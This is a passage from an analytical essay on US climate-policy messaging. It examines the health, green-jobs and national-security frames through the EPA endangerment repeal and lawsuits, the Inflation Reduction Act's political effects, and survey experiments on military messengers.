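On 14 September EPA repealed most of the 2024 power-plant standards and proposed to repeal the remaining greenhouse gas limits on power plants. EPA (2026) contrasted greenhouse gases with pollutants with a local or regional impact in its fact sheet, and called any harm to health from greenhouse gases "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted" to tie to American power plants. EPA put the savings at up to $310 billion. Earthjustice, which is suing over the vehicle repeal, notes that the 2024 standards were meant to bring net climate and health benefits of up to $370 billion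 over two decades.

EPA had also stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, in a January 2026 rule on gas turbines. An analysis of the rule's 2024 proposal had put those benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. EPA said the old figures gave a "false sense of precision", and it objected to their use in rules aimed at other pollutants. A spokesperson told Axios in *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) that not monetizing health effects did not mean ignoring them, and the agency said it would resume monetizing them once its models were good enough.

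Uncertainty is a weak reason for leaving the benefits out. EPA had published ranges for decades, and Resources for the Future point out that the turbine analysis discussed the uncertainty in its *costs* in only six lines and still counted them. EPA also questioned whether cleaner air does any good in places that already meet the national standard, which is where many of the co-benefits of climate rules occur. The research that Resources for the Future cite has found no safe threshold, though the size of the effect is less certain at low concentrations.

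### Where the lawsuits stand

The American Public Health Association and the American Lung Association were among the first to sue over the February repeal, alongside environmental groups, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Massachusetts followed in March with 24 other states and territories. On 5 October 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal while the case proceeds. It also refused some challengers' request to put the case on hold, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. The Climate Litigation Database listed no ruling on the merits in *American Public Health Association v. EPA* by late November.

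Many of the same groups have threatened a second suit, over procedure. They say EPA relied on modelling that it never showed the public (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). Their notice in June started a 180-day period that ends in the second week of December.

The administration's positions on the Clean Air Act are hard to reconcile. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for climate damages, and the Supreme Court scheduled argument in the case for 5 October. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting the companies, arguing that the act makes EPA the country's main regulator of greenhouse gases. Meanwhile, EPA was preparing to say that the act gives it no authority over greenhouse gases. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) quoted an environmental lawyer who accused EPA of trying to "have their cake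 and eat it, too".

### Did the health basis make climate rules sturdier?

The health argument held up on the facts. The endangerment finding survived a court challenge and all of Trump's first term. When his second administration set out to remove the finding, it gave up attacking the evidence that warming harms people.

The weakness was the link between those facts and the Clean Air Act, an old statute. Campaigners liked health arguments because they concern local, familiar harms, but carbon dioxide harms people by changing the whole planet's climate, wherever it is emitted. Lawyers who want to confine the Act to local pollution can use the same contrast between local and global harm that makes asthma a better story than melting ice. Relying on co-benefits probably made the legal case weaker still, because it let opponents say that the real benefits came from cutting soot, which other rules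 already cover.

A rule that limits soot directly has fared better so far. In June 2026 the same appeals court refused the Trump administration's request to throw out the tighter soot standard of 2024 (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). I wouldn't give this comparison too much weight, because the soot standard rests on a different part of the act and EPA can still try to replace it.

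A law written for carbon dioxide would have been much harder for a president to undo than the endangerment finding, but the Senate never voted on the cap-and-trade bill that the House passed in 2009. Without the health-or-welfare test, there would probably have been no federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars. If the courts restore the finding, it will look much sturdier than it does now.

### Switzerland and the UN talks

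European judges have cited harm to health in demanding emissions cuts under human-rights law. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for them by 16 votes to one. It held that the right to private and family life includes state protection from climate change's serious effects on life, health and quality of life. It found that Switzerland had violated that right, partly by missing an earlier emissions target and setting no carbon budget or equivalent national limit.

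The court was much stricter about personal harm. It allowed the association's claim but rejected those of four individual women because they had not shown that they were affected severely enough. So the health argument succeeded for a population but not for particular patients. Because of that argument, the court also asked for limits on emissions, when it might have asked only for cooler care homes. Enforcement is less certain, since two months later both houses of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

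In the UN climate talks, governments have found health easier to agree on, and the agreements have required less of them. The 1992 climate convention listed harm to human health among the adverse effects of climate change. At the 2023 talks in Dubai, which held the first official health day, more than 120 countries endorsed a declaration on climate and health that did not mention fossil fuels. At the 2025 talks, Brazil launched the Belém Health Action Plan, a voluntary plan for adaptation. It includes disease surveillance and preparing health services for extreme weather, which will be useful however much the world warms, but it sets no limits on emissions.

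## Did the promise of green jobs build support that lasted?

Campaigners for green jobs wanted to give people a financial reason to defend climate laws, as well as change their opinions. If a law brought a factory to town, the factory's workers and owners would want to keep the law, whatever they thought about climate change. Political scientists call this policy feedback. The usual American example is Social Security, the state pension, whose recipients oppose politicians who try to cut it.

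For green jobs to build lasting support for climate policy, public money has to produce factories and wind farms fairly quickly. People nearby have to notice them, like them and realize that a federal law helped to pay for them. Then those residents, or the companies involved, have to press politicians hard enough that even a party opposed to the law would rather leave it alone.

The United States tried using green jobs to build support on a large scale with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The law brought investment and jobs, much of it to places that vote Republican. Few people there credited the federal government, Democrats gained hardly any votes from it, and in July 2025 Congress ended or shortened many of the law's tax credits. The promise of jobs seems to have helped more in passing the law than in keeping it in place.

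### From the Apollo Alliance to Solyndra

Barack Obama took up the Apollo Alliance's idea in his successful 2008 presidential campaign, promising five million green jobs from $150 billion of public spending over ten years. That is 33 jobs for every $1 million, compared with about 10 implied by the Alliance's plan, though Obama was also counting on private money.

The recession gave Obama a chance to try it. *The employment impact of a green fiscal push* (Popp, Chen and colleagues, 2021) counts $62 billion of green investment in the stimulus law of February 2009 and estimates that it had created about 640,000 jobs by 2017, or slightly more than 10 per $1 million. That rate is close to what the Alliance had predicted and far below what Obama had.

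The estimate is uncertain, though. In the final version, Popp, Vona and colleagues (2022) gave a plausible range of zero to 25 jobs per $1 million. At the top of that range, each job cost $40,000 of public money. In an earlier draft, they had estimated 15 jobs per $1 million. They also reported there that nearly all the new jobs were manual, as campaigners had promised, but that wages for manual work did not rise.

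The jobs also came late, mostly between 2013 and 2017. Democrats had lost the House of Representatives in November 2010, and Obama faced voters for the last time in 2012, so most of the jobs came too late to build support for the policy before either election.

The failures came sooner. Solyndra, a California solar panel maker, received a $535 million federal loan guarantee in 2009, and Obama visited its factory the next year. The price of conventional panels then collapsed. Solyndra laid off about 1,100 people and, in September 2011, filed for bankruptcy. Republicans held hearings, and Mitt Romney, their 2012 presidential candidate, gave a press conference outside the empty building.

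The loan programme as a whole did reasonably well. Tesla repaid its $465 million loan nine years early, and by 2014 the government had earned more in interest than it had lost on defaults. But Solyndra was a specific company that had visibly shut down, while the jobs that Popp and colleagues counted show up only in a statistical comparison between areas.

### Do people prefer climate policy with jobs attached?

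People who expect climate action to help the economy are more willing to act. Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015), in *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries, most of them students. Participants said what they thought their country would be like if people acted on climate change, and how willing they were to do things like vote for green politicians, save energy or donate part of a prize they might win.

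Willingness to act was linked about as strongly to expecting economic and scientific progress as to believing that climate change is important. This was also true among the 908 people in the analysis who did not think climate change was real. Expecting reductions in problems such as pollution and disease, which health campaigners emphasize, had the weakest link to willingness overall.

These are correlations. People who already like climate policy tend to expect good things from it, so the survey can't show that telling people about jobs would increase their support. But economic messages made no significant difference overall in the five-country experiment that also tested health messages. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested economic and other reframings on Americans and also found little effect.

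A jobs message can raise support for renewable energy when nobody argues against it. In 2010 Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen tested arguments about federal support for wind and solar power on about a thousand Americans. Some people heard that renewable energy creates jobs or makes the country more independent. Others heard that it raises energy prices or threatens coal production, and some heard both sides. Urpelainen reported on The Society Pages, a social science website, that the positive messages alone raised support among both liberals and conservatives, but any negative message cancelled the gain, whatever it was about. American campaigns for renewable energy soon meet opposition, so the result for people who heard both sides is more realistic.

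Campaigners can also put jobs into the policy itself, as the Apollo Alliance did. In 2020, Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes tested such packages using conjoint experiments, which combine policies at random to measure how much each one adds to support. They tested 40 climate, social and economic policies on 2,476 Americans, according to an abstract on Auburn University's website. Adding a job guarantee, affordable housing or a $15 minimum wage made packages more popular. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* puts the gain at 6 to 14 percentage points for a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionized clean-energy jobs.

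It is less clear whether these measures won over Republicans. In an essay, Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) wrote that combining climate reforms with economic and social policy expands support "even among Republicans". The Climate Advocacy Lab's summary reports only that none of the economic measures reduced Republican support.

In *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) attribute the 2020 study's gain to Democrats. In their own experiment, they asked 2,521 American adults, half of them liberal and half conservative, about four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a clean-electricity requirement. One group saw the policies alone, while the others saw each policy with an extra measure. None of the extra measures raised support. Social justice measures, such as reserving some contracts for firms owned by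 women or racial minorities, reduced support among conservatives and did not increase it among liberals. Liberals were less supportive when the policies came with a pause on new environmental regulations, which did not win over conservatives. Leaf Van Boven, one of the researchers, thinks people oppose measures they dislike more strongly than they support measures they like (UC Santa Barbara, *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*).

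Economic redistribution made no significant difference, though the pattern resembled the one from 2020. Unionized clean-energy jobs were only one of four measures in that group, along with higher taxes on top earners, monthly cash payments and public health insurance, so this is a weak test of jobs in particular. Jobs still look like one of the safer additions to a climate bill because they please Democrats and don't put off many Republicans, though they fall short of winning Republicans over.

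### Whose jobs?

Stokes and Mildenberger expected fossil fuel companies to present any climate reform as harmful to low- and middle-income Americans. The most familiar version of this argument is that climate policy kills jobs, and some people do lose their jobs. When a coal plant closes, its workers and the owners of the shops where they spend their wages know they are being harmed, but most of the people who will build the wind farms that replace it don't yet know they will get that work.

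Green jobs may also be in different places from coal jobs. Pike (2025) points out in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment* that West Virginia, the best-known coal state, has received very little clean-energy investment, while North Carolina has received a lot despite having hardly any coal. Popp and colleagues found a similar problem with the stimulus, which created twice as many jobs as average in the areas whose workers already had the most green skills, and those areas tended to be the wealthiest. The researchers recommended that any future green spending include money for training.

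Opponents can use this counter-frame even when climate policy isn't responsible. After 2008, cheap gas from fracking took much of coal's market, and coal communities moved sharply towards the Republicans, according to research that Pike cites. Republican politicians blamed Obama's "war on coal".

Two decades of talk about green jobs have not convinced most Americans that climate action creates jobs. In *American Climate Policy Opinions*, Krosnick and MacInnis (2024) found that 35% expected it to increase the number of jobs in the country, about the same as the 39% in 2020, even though Congress had passed its largest clean-energy law in between. Opponents haven't convinced most people either, since only 27% thought climate action would reduce the number of jobs.

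### The Green New Deal before and after people had heard of it

In late 2018 left-wing Democrats and young activists began calling for a Green New Deal, a plan to decarbonize the economy and create jobs on the scale of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s. The resolution that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ed Markey introduced in Congress in February 2019 bundled these goals with a job guarantee and with health care and housing for everyone.

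The Green New Deal looked popular at first. In December 2018, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities described the plan to registered voters, most of whom had never heard of it, and asked whether they supported it. The description, which Exploring the Problem Space's *Poll* (2018) reproduces, began by saying that the plan would "produce jobs and strengthen America's economy", and attributed it to "some members of Congress" without naming a party. Mother Jones' *The Green New Deal Is Really Popular* reported that 81% of voters supported it, including 64% of Republicans.

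*Changes in Awareness of and Support for the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the survey was repeated in April 2019, many more Republicans had heard of the Green New Deal. Support among moderate Republicans had dropped from 75% to 64%, according to Gizmodo. Conservative Republicans, 57% of whom had supported it in December 2018, had mostly turned against it, while support among Democrats had barely changed.

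*The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (2019) links the drop in Republican support to growing familiarity with the plan and to conservative media. News reports, such as one by Courthouse News, called this the "Fox News effect". The link doesn't prove that Fox changed anyone's mind, because the Republicans who watch it most might have turned against the plan anyway.

The label may have reduced support. McConnell, writing about rural Americans and bundled climate policy, notes early observational evidence that the phrase "Green New Deal" may have become a partisan cue, a sign of which party is behind a plan. Benegal and Green's experiment in *Cost sensitivity, partisan cues, and support for the Green New Deal* varied the stated cost of real climate proposals and the party behind them. The party affected support, but the cost hardly did. Opponents of a green-jobs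 plan may therefore not need to win the argument about jobs if they can get their voters to see it as the other party's plan. The December poll measured support before opponents had a chance to do this.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

Democrats designed the Inflation Reduction Act to avoid some of these problems. Its climate measures were mostly tax credits for companies and households, with few costs that might provoke opposition. A company that built a solar farm and met the law's wage and apprenticeship rules could claim 30% of the cost. It could claim another 10 percentage points for using enough American components, and 10 more for building in a community that depended on fossil fuels.

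These rules affected what companies built and how. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Receipts* found that 74% of the money invested in major clean-energy projects under this law and the 2021 infrastructure law was tied to labour or community agreements. As the theory required, investment also went to Republican-leaning districts. No Republican in Congress had voted for the act, but districts that favoured Trump in 2020 received three times as much clean-energy and manufacturing investment as those that leaned towards Biden, according to a *Washington Post* analysis by Kommenda, Osaka and Muyskens (2024).

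*Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir, 2026) found that the location bonus changed some people's views. The study compared fossil-fuel areas that qualified for the bonus with similar areas that missed it because their unemployment was below the national average. The areas with the bonus gained 33% more renewable capacity, though the gap shrank to 11% after Balkir removed projects that companies had already planned. Construction wages were 7% higher in the areas with the bonus.

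Support for state rules requiring a minimum amount of renewable energy rose by 5 points relative to the comparison areas. Among Republicans who did not identify strongly with their party, it rose by about 10 points from a base of 50%. Parents in both parties also became more supportive, possibly because new wind and solar farms pay local taxes that fund schools.

This is probably the best evidence for policy feedback on climate, since it shows persuadable Republicans becoming more supportive of renewable energy after the investment arrived. But support for limiting carbon emissions, or for stricter air and water rules, did not rise in the same way.

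### Who got the credit?

People can like a new clean-energy project without knowing who helped to pay for it. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, surveyed 5,026 American adults in 2024 and measured how far each lived from the nearest new project. Only 27% had seen a new project in their community in the previous year. Those who lived closest were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to have noticed one than those farthest away in the same state, but they were not detectably more likely to hold Biden responsible. The results rule out an effect on that belief larger than about 7 points, but not a small one.

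DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* reports that 49% of people nationwide held their governor responsible for clean-energy investment, and 41% held Biden responsible. Even Democrats named their governor slightly more often than Biden.

Governors worked harder than the White House to get credit for clean-energy factories. Gazmararian and colleagues collected public statements about 327 factories and found that governors commented on considerably more of them than the White House did. Republican governors commented on 59% of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies, which have to get along with both parties, mostly thanked governors and local officials.

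When the Biden administration did speak about a factory, it mentioned the 2021 infrastructure law, which some Republicans had backed, more often than the Inflation Reduction Act. The researchers suspect that officials feared putting Biden's name on a project would turn people in Republican areas against it.

Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd found much the same thing when they interviewed people around two Ford battery plants for the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*. Ford expected to create 1,700 jobs at the plant in Calhoun County, Michigan, and 5,000 at the one in Hardin County, Kentucky, where that meant one job for every 22 residents. Nearly everyone they interviewed thought the jobs were a great benefit. But local leaders credited their state governments, which had helped provide land and incentives, and expected the plants to survive even if the federal government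 withdrew its support. They had some reason to think so, since Ford announced the Kentucky plant the year before the act passed. These leaders wanted public money for their own project and showed little interest in clean-energy incentives in general.

Leaders of the building unions did see the connection with federal policy, but one had trouble persuading members that Trump would undo measures that benefited them.

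The plants' opponents had an advantage in timing because they already lived in the area. In August 2024, before the Michigan plant had hired most of its workers, three candidates who objected to it won seats on the local township board by wide margins. In December 2025, Ford announced that it would shift both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the workers in Kentucky.

### The 2024 election

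Given all this, the investment was unlikely to win Kamala Harris many votes. Most researchers who compared counties with and without it found no effect on voting that they could distinguish from zero. *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* put the Democratic gain at 0.15 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.41. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) found no consistent effect in either direction in elections for president, Congress and governor.

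The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, did find a gain. Its report, *Industrial Policy Projects Boosted Harris and Hurt Trump*, estimates that each project under the act and two other Biden-era laws added 0.028 points to Harris's share of the vote relative to Biden's in 2020. The report puts the total at 0.11 points in a county with four projects, the median number. That would be 55 votes in a county where 50,000 people voted.

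Pike found a larger effect in counties where industry faced both foreign competition and pressure to cut emissions. Investment there that had reached the construction stage moved the vote 2 to 3 points towards the Democrats. In Michigan the effect faded with distance from the site. Results for subgroups are often flukes, but Pike had good reason to expect this one, because a town that has lost its factories will care more about getting a new one than a town that never had any. Counties that depended on producing fossil fuels either didn't shift or moved towards Trump, as most of the country did, which gives less support to the idea that green investment can win over coal country.

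The null results are better than they sound for a climate law. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* notes that voters did not punish the government for this law, although earlier studies had found that they did so for major climate reforms. Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* similarly contrasts the act's clean-energy tax credits, which provoked no comparable backlash, with Obama's health insurance law, which provoked the Tea Party movement.

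### July 2025

The theory faced one more test in Congress. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking their colleagues to preserve energy tax credits, partly because companies in their districts had relied on the credits when they invested. This was the response that supporters of the act had hoped for.

Four months later, all but two House Republicans voted for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending law, so at least 19 of the 21 signatories did. The law ended the credit for electric car buyers in September 2025. New wind and solar projects could qualify for credits only if they started construction within a year or were running by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries lasted longer, as did much of the support for factories.

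The beneficiaries had enough influence to soften the law. A few Republican senators, including Chuck Grassley and Joni Ernst of Iowa, which gets more than half its electricity from wind, pressed for gentler treatment of wind and solar. The final version gave developers a year to start construction and dropped a proposed tax on some of their projects. Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against the bill and criticized its energy provisions, though his main objection was to cuts in Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

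Policy bundling worked against the climate measures here, because House Republicans would have had to vote down their own party's tax cuts, which were in the same bill, to save the credits. Gazmararian and colleagues think Republicans might have felt more pressure to resist if more constituents had known what the act had done for their area. That may be true, but the pressure would have had to be very strong to outweigh the rest of Trump's programme.

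### Subsidies in place of a carbon price

Selling climate policy as a source of jobs also affects which policies get chosen. Politicians can show voters a new battery factory more easily than the effects of a carbon tax. If the aim is visible jobs at home, the natural policies are subsidies, rules that favour domestic products, and tariffs on foreign ones.

Economists generally prefer a price on carbon, through a tax or tradable permits. With a tax of $50 a tonne, a coal plant that emits about one tonne per megawatt-hour pays $50 more to produce each megawatt-hour, and a gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes pays $20 more. Power companies then have a reason to burn gas before coal and to build wind farms, and their customers have a reason to waste less electricity. The government doesn't have to pick the cheapest way to cut emissions. A subsidy for wind power pays the same whether the wind farm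 displaces coal or gas, and it gives nobody a reason to use less electricity. Balkir found that some of the subsidy money also goes to projects that companies would have built anyway.

Voters are less keen on carbon pricing. Montfort et al. (2023) call it the best solution in theory but note that higher carbon prices often lack public support, especially among conservatives. In Krosnick and MacInnis's survey, published by Resources for the Future, support for taxing companies' greenhouse gas emissions fell from 66% in 2020 to 54% in 2024.

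The Inflation Reduction Act put no price on greenhouse gases apart from a charge on methane leaks. *Same old story with a different ending*, based on 12 years of surveys and interviews with people who work on US climate policy, describes the act as a compromise that encouraged clean energy without punishing fossil fuel interests. The paper found little evidence that the act was reducing fossil fuel extraction, and the United States became the world's largest exporter of liquefied natural gas in 2023.

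This is a milder narrowing than fitting a soot filter to a coal plant, because the subsidies were for things that cut carbon. John Bistline and colleagues compared nine models in 2023 and found that US emissions would fall to 43–48% below their 2005 level by 2035 with the act, and to 27–35% below it without the act.

The conflict between jobs and emissions was sharper over trade. *Climate and energy policy in the United States* (2013) had warned that pairing climate with other concerns could allow those concerns to override it. In May 2024 Biden announced that tariffs would rise from 25% to 100% on Chinese electric cars and from 25% to 50% on Chinese solar cells. Cheap Chinese cars and panels would have helped Americans cut emissions faster. If, for example, solar power cost $1 million a megawatt with imported panels and $1.2 million with American ones, a $600 million budget would buy 600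 megawatts with imported panels but 500 with American ones. Supporting the factory jobs would then mean installing 100 fewer megawatts of solar power.

A more basic economic objection is that jobs can be a cost. If two power plants produce the same electricity and one needs twice as many workers, the extra workers make its electricity more expensive, and they could have been building houses or nursing the sick instead. In a deep recession they might otherwise be idle, so hiring them takes little away from other work. That was a decent argument for the 2009 stimulus, except that most of its green jobs appeared after the recession. When Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, unemployment was below 4%. People Bergquist and Shepherd interviewed around the Ford plants expected finding enough workers to be one of the main difficulties.

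The objection is weaker where work is scarce, and the act's bonus for fossil-fuel communities partly targeted such places. But job creation is a poor general reason for the country to cut emissions. The main benefit is less warming, and a cheaper way of getting it would often employ fewer people.

Defenders of the jobs approach can accept most of this and reply that a carbon price was not politically possible. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023), in *Public Opinion Foundations of the Clean Energy Transition*, describe how the act avoided the barriers in public opinion that had stopped earlier bills. The cap-and-trade bill of 2009 failed in the Senate. The act passed in 2022 only with the vice president's casting vote, and it needed the support of Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat who was very unlikely to have voted for a carbon tax.

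The reply is convincing about 2022 but less convincing as a claim that subsidies last, since Congress cut back the act's credits within three years. Carbon prices have a mixed record of lasting. Australia repealed its own in 2014 after two years, and Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge in 2025 even though households received rebates, but the European Union's carbon market has run since 2005.

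Congress created the investment credit in 1978 and the production credit in 1992, and renewed them many times, often with Republican votes and little public attention. They came under far heavier attack after they became part of a Democratic president's best-known achievement. Their cost had also grown, which gave Republicans looking for money another reason to cut them. In an interview with Heatmap, an energy news site, Gazmararian discussed how politicians who claim credit for a policy may make it harder to preserve.

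## Did the security frame persuade conservatives?

The security frame mostly did not persuade conservatives to support climate policy. In some experiments, a security message from a soldier or from military leaders made American conservatives more likely to accept that warming is real or dangerous, but it did not increase their support for policies to cut emissions. In other experiments, security messages put Republicans off. An argument about dependence on imported energy appealed more to Republicans, but it put Democrats off.

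### Why send a general?

Campaigners hoped to use two things that conservatives tend to value, national defence and the armed forces. *A call to arms for climate change* (Motta, Ralston and Spindel, 2021) sets out the reasoning. Americans trust the armed forces a great deal, especially on the right. The forces also have a conservative reputation, so people don't expect a soldier to warn about climate change, and they tend to give more weight to an unexpected endorsement.

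A climate warning from service members would also be sincere. In a January 2019 survey by Motta and colleagues, nearly two-thirds of service members expected climate change to cause military conflict over food and water, and more than three-quarters expected it to damage US bases. The naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, was already flooding about ten times a year.

In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) drew on nearly 12,000 survey interviews and found that senior officers could slightly shift public attitudes under certain conditions. But that research was about going to war, on which officers are the obvious experts.

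Frank Luntz, a Republican consultant who had once advised opponents of climate action, also came to recommend the security frame. According to Viewpoint Vancouver's *Climate Change* (2010), his message research with the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, found that security beat every other reason for supporting cap-and-trade. That finding doesn't show that the security argument changed anyone's mind.

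### Zhou's backfire

The best-known evidence against the frame comes from *Full of Hot Air* (Zhou 2016), a Duke University doctoral dissertation. Around the start of March 2014, Zhou randomly assigned 476 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents to nine groups of about 53.

Eight of the nine groups read a paragraph in which a fictional former congressman, Jay Goreham, called for action on climate change. He was a Republican in half the versions and a Democrat in the other half, and each version based his argument on free markets, national security, justice for the poor or natural disasters. In the security version, he warned that food and water shortages would destabilize developing countries, which could bring hostile regimes to power and spread dangerous weapons. The ninth group, the control, read only that climate change was one of the most discussed issues in American politics.

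Zhou then asked whether the government should regulate and tax big emitters more, and whether government action was the best way to deal with climate change. Zhou combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 18, with 9 as neutral. The control group averaged 8.6. Readers of the security message averaged about 6.1 when Goreham was described as a Republican and 6.3 when described as a Democrat.

That is a true backfire effect, and a large one, at about half a standard deviation.

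Zhou attributes the drop to motivated reasoning, the tendency to process information in a way that protects existing beliefs. In this account, a committed Republican recognizes that the message supports the other side's cause, thinks of objections, and ends up with more of them than before. Consistent with this, the drop was 3.2 points among the 37% who were highly interested in politics and only 0.2 points among the rest. People who read the messages also became surer of their opinions.

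The result is weaker than its reputation suggests, however. *Polarization may cause climate communication to backfire* (2016), Duke's press release, reported that all eight messages backfired. All eight groups did score lower than the control group, but the difference was statistically significant for only three: the two security groups and the one that read the Democrat's appeal for the poor. All eight comparisons also used the same control group of about 53 people, so if those people happened to be unusually friendly to climate policy, every message would appear to backfire. When Zhou combined the eight message groups, the drop was 1.3 points, just short of the usual standard of significance.

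In a commentary for the website RealClimate, Zhou (2016) wrote that persuading Republicans was not impossible, but that campaigners might get more for their effort from Democrats and independents who were sympathetic but not yet active.

Goreham's most striking phrase, that climate change could "cripple the security environment", came from Admiral Samuel Locklear, who commanded US forces in the Pacific. Zhou attributed the admiral's words to a politician, so the experiment tested the security argument without the messenger who was supposed to make it persuasive.

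### Adding the uniform

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, tested whether a message's source changes its effect. In July 2018 they recruited 1,850 Americans through Mechanical Turk and gave each person one of two messages. The security message warned of migration and of conflict over land or water that could lead to war. The environmental message warned of coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires. Both called for energy efficiency and renewable energy to cut emissions. The researchers attributed each person's message to military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, climate scientists or "some groups".

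Attributing the security message to military leaders affected the belief closest to their expertise. Republicans who read the message rated climate change as a threat to national security at 2.56 out of 5 on average when the source was military leaders, and 2.09 when it was "some groups". Their support for laws promoting efficiency and renewable energy barely differed, at 4.68 and 4.55 out of 7, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

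The comparison was always with the same message from an unnamed source, so the gain of 0.47 is what the messenger added. It doesn't show that a security message from military leaders worked better than no message or an ordinary environmental one. Republicans who read the *environmental* message from "some groups" rated the threat to national security at 2.48, almost as high as those who read the security message from military leaders. The military leaders may partly have made up for a security message that did rather badly without them.

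These results are also quite noisy. Bolsen and colleagues report 56 comparisons among Republicans (four named sources, two messages and seven questions) and mark 14 as significant at a fairly loose threshold. About 11 would pass that threshold by chance if the sources made no difference. The comparisons aren't independent, so this is only a rough check, but it is a reason not to build a campaign on any one of them.

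Supporters of the frame were less cautious. In *New Study Highlights Military Leadership Impact on Climate Change Perceptions*, written for the Center for Climate & Security, a policy institute, Kodack concluded that trusted sources can persuade audiences who might otherwise be sceptical. This fairly describes the result on beliefs about the threat but leaves out the result on laws.

Motta and colleagues wondered whether an ordinary soldier might be more persuasive than a general. Both parties had started using retired senior officers as spokespeople, so a general might look political. In May 2019 the researchers showed about 1,700 Americans a short opinion article. Its author was either a climate scientist or a soldier with ten years in the Army, and it covered climate change's effects on either the environment or national security. A control group read about the history of baseball.

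In the researchers' model, 16% of the most conservative respondents in the control group believed that humans are causing climate change, compared with 38% of those who read the soldier's message on national security. The share who thought climate change very or extremely dangerous was also higher, at 31% compared with 19%, but this difference was only marginally significant. These are big differences for a single article, and they appeared among people campaigners had found very hard to persuade.

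The role of the security frame is less clear. The soldier's article about the environment had nearly as large an effect on belief, although that effect was only marginally significant. Readers may therefore have responded more to the soldier than to the subject.

Neither of the soldier's articles made conservatives more supportive of climate policies such as limits on power-plant emissions. Motta and colleagues suggest this may be because the articles didn't propose any such policies. That can't fully explain the result, since the messages in the 2018 experiment did call for renewable energy, and military leaders still failed to raise Republican support for it.

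Two other experiments make military messengers look even less useful. In *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, Singh and Swanson (2017) surveyed 1,053 Americans in March 2015. Participants read about security, human rights or the environment, with or without a line naming an official source, and then rated the importance of climate policy from 0 to 10. For the security text, the source was the Department of Defense.

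No message raised the average rating above the control group's 7.1. Republicans who saw a message with its source rated climate policy about 1.5 to 2 points lower than Republicans in the control group. The drop was biggest for the environmental text, which came from the National Academy of Sciences, so the backfire was not specific to the security frame. When people instead ranked climate change against five other global issues, such as terrorism, the messages did not backfire among Republicans.

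The security text in that experiment was also an odd test of the frame. It contained no call for lower emissions, and it ended with a promise that the Defense Department would keep pace with the changing climate and continue protecting the country. A reader could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon was already handling the problem.

*Do Source cues or frames matter* (Payne, Gainous and Merry, 2021) compared the military and the EPA as sources of messages about security or the economy. Attributing a message to the military generally weakened belief that humans are causing climate change, among both Republicans and Democrats, while attributing it to the EPA had a more positive effect. The theory predicted nearly the opposite, because the EPA writes the climate rules that Republicans object to and the military was the most trusted public institution in the country.

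### Foreign oil and failing states

"National security" can mean several things, and most of these experiments tested only one. Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, argue that loose definitions had hampered earlier research. Their survey experiment compared three themes within the frame: global instability, which Zhou's message described through droughts and collapsing governments; localized threats; and energy security, meaning the country's dependence on others for energy.

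The energy dependence message had the strongest effect, and the most consistent one within each party. On both outcomes that Gainous and Merry measured, it moved Republicans towards concern or action on climate change and Democrats away from it. It also changed how much people's climate attitudes depended on their feelings about parties and candidates, and those feelings are much of what divides the two sides. The researchers concluded that campaigners should use the message only with audiences it suits.

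That is easier to do in a survey than in a national campaign, where a speech to Republicans in Texas can reach Democrats in Oregon within minutes. It is also unclear why Democrats reacted badly. They may have heard an argument for more American drilling, which would be a reasonable interpretation. A new well at home can satisfy a voter who worries only about foreign suppliers, but it does not reduce emissions, because burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide whether the oil came from Saudi Arabia or Texas.

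Luntz had seen this problem in 2010. Viewpoint Vancouver reported that ending dependence on Middle Eastern oil appealed to Americans across the political spectrum, but that Luntz's research suggested talking about security from *dirty* fuels, so that people would not simply back more domestic extraction. The argument about foreign oil has since lost some of its factual basis, because the United States became a net exporter of petroleum in 2020. Advocates can still cite world oil prices, which affect what American drivers pay wherever the oil comes from.

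So the version of the security frame that appeals most to Republicans is also one that opponents of climate policy can easily adopt.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

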